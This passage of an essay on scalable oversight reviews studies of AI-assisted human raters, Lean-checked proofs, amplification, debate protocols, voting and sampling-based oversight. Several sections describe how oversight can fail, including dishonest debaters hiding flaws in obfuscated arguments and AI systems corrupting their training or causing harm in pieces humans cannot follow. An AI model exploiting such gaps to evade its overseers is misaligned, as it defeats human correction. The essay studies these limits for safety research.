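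The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one, among the simplest, did significantly better than no help. It showed raters the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. With this help and a majority vote, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

By a later round, raters from the same pool were more practiced, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse.

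Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, extended this work to 3,957 questions, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer of three raters as the human verdict. They tried two kinds of AI help. In one, the AI offered three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, it broke the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

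Overall accuracy hardly moved. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But these averages conceal two large changes in opposite directions, which appear when the questions the AI got right are separated from those it got wrong:

| Help given to raters | Raters' accuracy where the AI was right | Raters' accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0%, not significant |
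| The same, plus reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 86% | Significantly lower |
| Three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks, mostly filled in (Shi and colleagues) | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

An overseer is useful in the cases in the last column, where the AI is wrong. Where the AI is right, the developer could have accepted its answer without asking anyone. At the rates that Shi and colleagues found, raters would correct 367 of 1,000 errors without help, but only 206 when they could see three possible answers. The raters also recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the subtasks.

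The subtask method is a small-scale version of decomposition, and it shows how easily the human part of the work can shrink. On one set of questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly read its answers. The comparisons between groups of raters were not a controlled experiment on the effects of help, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models did badly. But the pattern agrees with what Jain's team found when they showed people the AI's verdict and reasoning. Help that pulls people towards the AI's opinion reduces the work behind each verdict but also makes the verdict less useful as a check.

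Shi and colleagues report that taking substantially more time did not consistently make people more accurate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of time and research at greater length, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Their participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first of their two studies, 192 people spent about seven minutes on each question and could talk to a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the chatbot alone scored 75%. Participants who first read the AI's arguments for both answers were no more accurate overall, though they did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

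The second study gave participants much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and half also received a GPT-4-generated list of points to check. People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%, so neither group did better than if they had agreed with GPT-4 every time. Research increased the probability that participants gave to the correct answers, but it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers when those were wrong.

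Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that many participants succeeded by answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows.

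These results weaken the third premise more than the first. Experts or careful raters had already established an answer to every question in these experiments, so someone could reach a good verdict at some price. Giving people without the relevant training more time or an assistant failed to produce the same verdicts. A budget that counts only hours therefore hides the difference between an hour of a freelancer's work and an hour of a surgeon's.

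The first premise is much harder to test. Researchers can score verdicts only on questions that somebody can answer, which excludes the cases where the premise would fail. Developers can still look for warning signs by spending more and more on reviewing the same few actions. If the experts' verdicts settle and agree, cost is probably the obstacle. If the verdicts keep changing or drift towards whatever the AI said, more spending is unlikely to help.

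### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the best example for those who think quality and throughput can be separated. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI can write a proof in enough detail for a small program to check every step. Checking needs no human judgement, so checking a thousand proofs takes little more human effort than checking one. The value claim also holds, because a correct proof stays correct whatever other proofs are written.

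OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is an extreme example of this. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices, which are n-by-n grids of numbers, takes about n³ steps. For more than fifty years, mathematicians tried to find the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated paper that proved the answer is exactly 9/4. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method.

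Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had not, but he admits in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field. The result is therefore well beyond what people could do unaided, and specialists' intuition would have been a poor guide to whether it was right.

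A reader can check whether the result is right without reading most of the 111 pages. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the Lean file that states the theorem is short and readable. It describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, requires the output to equal the product of the two matrices, and defines the exponent as the lowest rate of growth that such programs can achieve. The theorem is that this exponent equals 9/4. A separate tool confirms that the formal proof establishes exactly that statement and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

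The formal proof behind this short statement runs to 257,771 lines of Lean in 592 files, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from scratch for the audit, and two independent checking programs accepted all of it. Using two is a sensible precaution because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the other.

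The saving grows with the amount of work. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten major open problems. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten took about $2,000 worth of computation. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on noze's company blog, points out that someone checking what the proofs establish has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. In October OpenAI released another 722 papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that around 45% of these came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

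### What people still have to judge

A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the intended one. A mistake in a definition can make a theorem trivial or change what it is about, and the checker will still accept the proof. Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for many of OpenAI's October papers.

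The matrix result has a mild gap of this kind. The main theorem in the written paper covers programs that can divide and gives a definite minimum number of operations for every size of matrix. The formal version leaves out both. Maier explains that the missing division makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, programs can avoid division and keep the same exponent. But someone had to compare the two statements and know Strassen's result to see that leaving out division was harmless.

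Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a larger gap in another OpenAI result, on the equations that describe fluid flow. They show that the formal proof does not follow the argument in the written paper. They distinguish between two tasks that people tend to confuse. The first is finding any proof that Lean accepts for a theorem that has already been translated correctly. The second is translating a whole text, including its arguments, without changing the meaning. Completing the first task shows that the theorem is true, but the argument in the paper could still be wrong.

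If an overseer only wants to know which theorems are true, finding a proof is enough and people only have to read the statements, but learning from the written arguments takes much more work. Henry Yuen, a quantum information theorist, experienced this difference when OpenAI proved a stronger version of a theorem he had published in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but writes, "I don't understand it yet." Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), calling belief in a Lean-checked result "basically an appeal to authority" until one has studied it personally.

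People can come to understand a result later, at their own pace. OpenAI published the faster multiplication method in early October, and by the end of the month an expert had explained it for colleagues in Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. When a theorem has a formal proof, nobody has to wait for an explanation like this to know whether it is true. Formal checking separates judging a result from understanding it, while Shlegeris's first premise assumes that the two come together.

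Correctness is also only one part of quality. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the matrix paper contained a second important result that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. While proving the main theorem, the model had also proved a new lower limit on the size of circuits that detect repeated items in a list. The checker had processed that step like every other line, but two outside mathematicians recognised its importance after reading the paper.

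Few kinds of work outside mathematics can be specified as exactly as a theorem, but software sometimes comes close. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model translate part of the company's software into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells software verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. They add that a checked proof covers only the model of the program it uses and the specification, the formal description of what the program should do. As proofs get easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck.

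A good specification could help the company with 10,000 code changes a day more than any assistant could. Experts would write it once and a machine could check every later change against it, so the need for human judgement would no longer grow with the number of changes. The guarantee would cover only what the experts had thought to write down. For example, a change could satisfy a specification that no customer can ever read another customer's files, but still make the program so confusing that customers share their files with the wrong people.

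## Whether small judgements add up to a sound judgement of the whole

Few AI projects have a specification that covers everything people care about, so people have to judge most of the work themselves, and each person can take in only a small part of it. Iterated amplification deals with this by splitting questions into subquestions. Shlegeris's argument about cost assumes that people can judge actions one at a time. Both depend on small verdicts adding up to a sound verdict on the whole.

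Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that small judgements would add up to a sound judgement of the whole. He explained why in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies.

### Workers who live for one day

Yudkowsky began with a point he expected Christiano to accept. Even if every part of a system is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, the whole system may not be. He compared this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. But the person can't use the room to order the meal they want, because good intentions can guide only what a person understands.

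Christiano described a large amplified system as a crowd of people who each live for one day and refer questions to one another, without anyone seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky then asked how such a crowd could invent Hessian-free optimization if each worker arrived knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening.

Hessian-free optimization is a way of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, and the gradient gives the slope of the error for each parameter. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which show how each slope changes as any parameter moves. These help a training program choose better steps, but for a network with a million parameters the table would have a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing out the table by calculating its effect in one direction at a time. Yudkowsky chose this example because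 he could think of no everyday metaphor for the method. Someone can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but designing the method requires actual calculus.

The workers could still produce the method by carrying out the steps of a program that understood calculus for them. Yudkowsky compared such a worker to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The workers' decency would then not affect the result, because they couldn't tell whether the system was using the method for good or evil.

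Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned." In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something inside it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to build weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization if they are combined badly. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed.

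For Yudkowsky to be right, some important tasks must require an understanding that one worker can't gain in a day and that the workers can't build up by passing messages. For Christiano to be right, every important task must have a split in which the workers understand their own parts and how those parts fit together, and they must be able to find that split. People's long-run conclusions must also be good enough, because Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like.

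Yudkowsky illustrated that last requirement with the game of Go. AlphaGo, the program Christiano had offered as a model of amplification, could improve by learning from its own searches because the rules determine who has won. Yudkowsky imagined a different program whose moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a second program to imitate a long run of the first would save time, but the moves still wouldn't improve past that point, because neither program gets outside information about which moves are better. Christiano didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers.

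The one-day limit is a result of throughput. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's training method needed so many recorded examples that people couldn't supply them if each one took a month. A developer who can pay for 20,000 days of work can collect 20,000 examples from people given a day each, or 1,000 from people given a working month each. Someone with a month could learn some calculus, so the demand for examples limits how much each overseer can understand. This is one way throughput affects the judgement claim.

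Christiano proposed settling the matter with experiments on simpler tasks, because machine learning in 2018 was far from able to invent new algorithms. It now can, as shown by the matrix multiplication method that OpenAI published in October 2026. But that result does little to settle this dispute, because a fair test would need workers who are each too limited to understand the algorithm alone.

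Yudkowsky also pointed out that checking whether work does what it should is much easier than checking that it does nothing else. Anyone can run a program and see that it solves a Rubik's Cube. The same program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, and watching it solve more cubes would not reveal this. Christiano agreed that amplification alone doesn't solve the problem. He hoped that a smarter overseer who can see into the weaker agent's reasoning could detect such side effects.

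### Defending a network

Security work mostly means showing that something bad can't happen, and it was one of OpenAI's examples of a task for iterated amplification. To defend a collection of servers and routers, a person would ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The first two questions are smaller versions of the original job, but the third may be as hard as the job itself.

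Suppose the person studying the servers finds one that accepts administrators' commands without a password, but only from addresses inside the network. They report a minor weakness, because outsiders don't have such an address. The person studying the routers finds one that outsiders can trick into passing on messages that seem to come from inside. They also report a minor weakness, because servers normally ask for a password. An attacker who uses both weaknesses can take over the server.

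Someone answering the question about interaction will miss this attack if they receive only the two ratings. They need to know what each rating depends on, but neither specialist can tell which details matter without knowing about the other device. If both specialists pass on everything they know, the person who combines their reports has to understand the whole network, which was too big a job for one person.

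The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. A network of 20 devices has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of two or more in total.

A supporter of decomposition would answer that people can split this question too. One person could list every assumption about incoming messages that the servers rely on, and others could check whether each router breaks each assumption. With 30 assumptions and ten routers, there are 300 small questions, one of which exposes the attack. This is a good answer when someone can write the list, but it doesn't help with an assumption that nobody noticed they were making.

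OpenAI's experiments used five toy tasks in which a short fixed rule, such as adding one to a distance, combined the subanswers, and each subanswer contained everything the next step needed. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks in which combining the subanswers is the hard part.

Engineers can sometimes make the question easier by changing the network. If every server requires a password from everyone, the router's weakness no longer affects the servers, and the separate reports become more reliable. In Simon's terms, the network is then closer to decomposable.

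### When someone can point to the flaw

Debate between two AI systems is another way to reach a verdict on the whole from a few small human judgements. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved how much human effort this can save in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

The simplest version of the protocol assumes that human judgement is completely consistent. One debater writes out a full argument as a series of steps that a person could each judge. The other debater names a step that it considers wrong, and a human judge checks only that step, whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it also limits the honest debater's computation to slightly more than solving the problem would take.

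The paper's example is a long legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But paying experts to read an entire contract for each training label would be far too expensive. With two debaters, the expert reads only the disputed sentences. After training, the developers accept the contract unless the second debater objects.

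This is Shlegeris's view of oversight in mathematical form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that people could have judged the entire argument by reading it very carefully, so debate only has to save them time. The paper leaves open what happens when an AI's reasoning has no version of manageable length that people could follow, or when people consistently misjudge certain questions.

Real judgements vary from person to person, which makes the problem harder. Suppose an AI, acting as the first of two debaters, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method. The AI has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three quarters. If the second debater objects, the developers put the question to human raters. The first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

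Small errors in these estimates can add up. In an argument with 10,000 steps, a shift of one part in 10,000 at every step could change the final answer completely. The researchers therefore introduce a number K to bound this effect. If no judgement shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². If K stays constant, that number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but in the worst case K is as large as the number of steps and debate doesn't reduce the human judgement needed.

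A constant number can also be large. When K is 1, the paper's formula requires the verifier to collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Researchers often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, and a practical version might need far fewer judgements, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a small number is enough.

### Flaws that nobody can find

These results depend on the second debater finding the mistake and on the first writing out every step. For a large change to a program, the first debater would have to explain how and why every piece of code works. Recursive debate needs much less writing. The first debater makes a few broad subclaims, the second picks one to dispute, and the first splits that one into smaller claims. They repeat this until a person can judge the claim still in dispute.

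A dishonest debater can choose the subclaims so that nobody knows which one to dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. For example, a dishonest debater could claim that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. These ranges are enough because any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root. With a number this small, the opponent can find the false claim with a few divisions.

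For a 600-digit number, the same argument covers about 10³⁰⁰ possible factors. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor. They know that one of the subclaims is false and can't work out which. Much of modern cryptography relies on nobody knowing a fast way to find such factors.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Each step is easy to judge, since a person only has to check whether one number divides another, but there are too many steps for anyone to check them all. The honest debater can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

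The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. It arose unplanned in earlier experiments where people debated physics questions, and it affects amplification too. One response is to remove the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the verifier.

### Guessing how likely each part is to be wrong

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the second debater an easier job. In their protocol one AI system, the prover, makes claims, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true:

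1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the same way.
4. At the end, a person judges the one small claim that is left.

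The prover scores points in each round if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and a bigger error is worth more. The points available increase from round to round, so an honest prover that loses points early can win them back when the estimator's false probabilities conflict with each other or with the human verdict.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither it nor the estimator can identify the false one. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

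An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If these conditions fail, the estimator can still defeat false arguments but may also defeat true ones, which makes the protocol less useful, though no less safe.

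The guarantee also covers only average performance over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. It requires the prover to split each claim into only a few parts, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one uses the correct answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find one.

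An earlier version of the paper's main theorem, which is about finding flaws in long arguments, had a mistake caused by the way the paper defined stability. Experts overlooked it for a while before three of the paper's authors found and corrected it.

### How much depends on each part

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplified the protocol and strengthened the guarantee. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The second can object that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, and if the objection is right, the first debater loses. If the second debater doesn't object, it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater on every individual question, whatever the other does.

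Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support it. The first debater says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 do not, and checking one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding such a paper. If the first debater says only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and the second debater may have to check all 50.

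The table adds a case in which all 99 subclaims must be true. The last column is for a debate that goes down three levels, with the same structure at each.

| What the conclusion needs | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Chance that one check finds a false one | Chance of reaching a false one after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99, with 66 claimed | 17 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 59 |
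| A majority of 99, with 50 claimed | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 | 1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

For the majority of 66, a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose the mistake. Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol can't be improved much. If an argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any method that relies only on people's verdicts needs roughly ρᵈ verdicts to find the flaw. A method that needs fewer would have to use other information, such as knowledge of how people reach their verdicts.

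A secure network belongs in the last row of the table. It is safe only if every possible attack fails, so one wrong subclaim can make the conclusion false. If the second debater can find the weakness, the risk is small, because the judge needs to examine only that weakness. The serious risk is a weakness that comes from an unusual combination neither debater can find. Adding independent layers of defence would help, because an attack would then succeed only if several subclaims were wrong together.

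A mathematical proof is equally sensitive, since one false step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Small judgements are most likely to add up to a sound overall judgement for the second kind of claim, where no single judgement matters very much. The pieces of evidence must also be independent. If 66 papers all rely on the same faulty data set, they count as one piece of evidence.

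### A million steps without a mistake

Work done in sequence is also sensitive to small error rates. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of s steps succeeds with probability pˢ. A worker who gets 99% of steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without a mistake. The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who has to give 100 correct verdicts in a row.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that voting can overcome this. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading language models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle only up to five or six disks.

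The researchers gave every move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. They repeated each call, counting each reply as a vote, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. They also threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without error.

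If a model is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). Over the full puzzle, this has a dramatic effect:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution if 99% of answers are right | Chance if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically zero | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 votes | Practically zero | 35% |
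| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks can be feasible. But voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the model is right 40% of the time on some step, requiring a lead of three votes gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%. The step that needed the most voting took 18 rounds, which suggests that some positions were unusually confusing for the model.

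Human overseers can make the same mistake, and voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw an AI's three suggested answers were right on only about a fifth of the questions that the AI got wrong. Adding more such raters would mostly have made the wrong verdict look more certain.

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately put the method of solving the puzzle in the prompt, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They note that models often suggest the same strategy themselves. They also decided in advance what counted as a step. The position of the disks contains all the information required for the next call, so the puzzle has no equivalent of the hidden interaction between a server and a router. In an early test, a more general version of the system split problems by itself and gave promising results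 on multiplying large numbers. The researchers say it remains to be seen which tasks resist this kind of decomposition.

Their experiment is strong evidence that small, unreliable steps can add up to a large, reliable result when someone supplies a good decomposition. It provides much less evidence about whether the workers could recognise a bad one. The researchers expect narrow tasks to improve safety because developers can audit and restrict each agent more easily. Yudkowsky's objection applies here, because an agent that sees only one move can't tell what the whole sequence is for.

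### Experts who can only rule answers out

People in most professions already divide difficult judgements by field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses this division to measure how often an AI system is right when no expert can identify the right answer.

Suppose a medical question has four possible answers, each from a different specialty. The researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the answer from that specialist's field is correct. A cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. That would show the AI was wrong if it chose heart disease, but an AI that chose another answer may still be wrong.

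A wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the one that the specialist ruled out. The share of questions on which the AI gets caught is therefore a third of its true error rate. If it avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time, its error rate is about 30% and its accuracy 70%. With K possible answers, and q as the share of ruled-out answers that the AI avoids, the general formula is

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

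These verdicts contain less information than ordinary labels, so the method needs more of them. For an AI with 70% accuracy and four possible answers, about 386 ruled-out answers give as precise an estimate as 100 ordinary labels. With ten possible answers, the number rises to about 1,243. Using the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents improved the agents' performance.

Here the small judgements add up to a measurement of the AI's general accuracy, but they often can't show whether its answer for a particular patient is right. The method also assumes that exactly one of the listed answers is correct and that each falls within one specialist's field. If a heart drug is harming a patient's kidneys, the cardiologist and the kidney specialist may each correctly say that the patient has no disease from their own field. Someone has to add the drug's effect on the kidneys to the list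 before anyone can confirm it.

### Consistent judges with an inconsistent verdict

Even when every overseer understands the whole problem, combining their judgements can go wrong. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a three-judge court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

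| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. Most of the judges accept that there was a valid contract, and most accept that the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not liable. This inconsistency, known as the discursive dilemma, means that the defendant loses if the court votes on the two conditions and applies the law to the results, but wins if it votes only on liability.

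Adding conditions can make the conflict sharper. List and Pettit imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different condition is unmet, so all three oppose the plan. But each condition still has a majority of two to one, so a group that votes on the conditions separately will adopt a plan that none of its members supports.

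A different voting rule can't remove the problem completely. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept whatever consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight, decide each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and still always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

Decomposition usually means voting on the conditions. An overseer team might accept an AI's code change if it works, is secure and is easy to maintain, and take a separate vote on each. Suppose three overseers each judge every condition with 80% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent. Both procedures then make errors, but different ones:

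| What is true of the code change | Chance of accepting it after votes on each condition | Chance of accepting it after one vote on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| It meets all three conditions | 72% | 52% |
| It fails exactly one condition | 8.3% | 4.5% |

Voting on the conditions accepts far more of the good changes, because overseers can outvote each other's mistakes on each condition. It also accepts almost twice as many of the bad ones. The better procedure depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad change than to reject a good one. For a change that could expose customers' data, the team might require both votes to pass, and discuss the change as a whole whenever the two results differ.

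## Judging a sample and trusting the rest

No team could give every code change several votes and a discussion. The simplest alternative is to carefully judge a random sample of the work and infer the quality of the rest.

The company whose AI agents submit 10,000 code changes a day could pick 400 of them at random and give each the full two-hour review. If 20 are faulty, the best estimate of the overall failure rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence range of about 3% to 8%. That range would barely change if the agents submitted ten million changes a day, because precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. The review would take 800 hours of human work in either case.

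The inference is sound under three conditions:

- The sampled items come from the same source as the items in use. Changes that the agents wrote last month, or wrote for a test, may not resemble today's.
- The verdicts are right. If reviewers always overlook one kind of security hole, a larger sample only gives a more precise count of the other faults.
- The losses add up, so that total harm is close to the average harm per item times the number of items. Ten faulty changes that each take an hour to repair cost ten hours, but ten that fail at the same moment might take down the whole service.

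### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano made a theoretical case for relying on average performance. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system, so they can keep training it on the decisions that actually come up. When circumstances change, the system may do badly until it is retrained on the new kind of decision, but its mistakes before then do little harm.

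The formal version compares the real system with an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most any single decision can matter, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to keep the real system's total shortfall relative to the aligned one within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Suppose a decision can cost at most $10, k is 100 and the constant is 1. The limit is $1 million over the first million decisions, or $1 each, and $10 million over the first 100 million, or 10 cents each.

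A series of possible histories shows why losses add up here. In the first history, the aligned system makes every decision. In each later one, the real system takes over one more decision, starting from the beginning, until it makes them all. Neighbouring histories differ by a single decision worth at most ρ, so the total shortfall is the sum of many small ones, which training can reduce. The mathematical guarantee for this kind of training covers only convex problems, where any local minimum of the error is also a global one, and this is not true of neural networks. Christiano expects a similar result anyway, because difficulty in finding the best network should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike.

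The argument also supposes that developers can compute the value of each decision exactly. Christiano admits that they can't, since the best choice may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. Low stakes don't solve this problem. Even in a world he imagines with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, AI could do enormous damage, because the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand." An overseer who sampled those pieces would find nothing wrong.

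The argument doesn't cover catastrophes. It requires that AI systems can't seize resources or corrupt their own training before developers have time to retrain them. The possible damage in that time is ρk, which depends on throughput. If a system makes decisions ten times as fast and retraining time stays the same, k becomes ten times larger. The situation may then no longer be low-stakes, even though each decision is as good as before.

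*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe, has the same limit. It applies only where an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions. When the stakes are high, developers can't let the system make mistakes and then train them away, so they lose their reason to expect a steady error rate after release. The sketch suggests that alignment research by early, carefully controlled AI systems might still count as low-stakes. For riskier uses, developers might apply similar methods to candidate actions before the system carries them out.

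### Ten million uses

A standard that rises with use soon takes many samples to check. Suppose an overseer examines 3,000 random outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000, so the overseer can rule out only rates above that with 95% confidence. In general, n checks without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level, which statisticians call the rule of three.

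The table applies this rule to a system that people will use ten million times. The last column assumes two hours per check and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Checks without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in 10 million uses | Years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300 |
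| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 30,000 |

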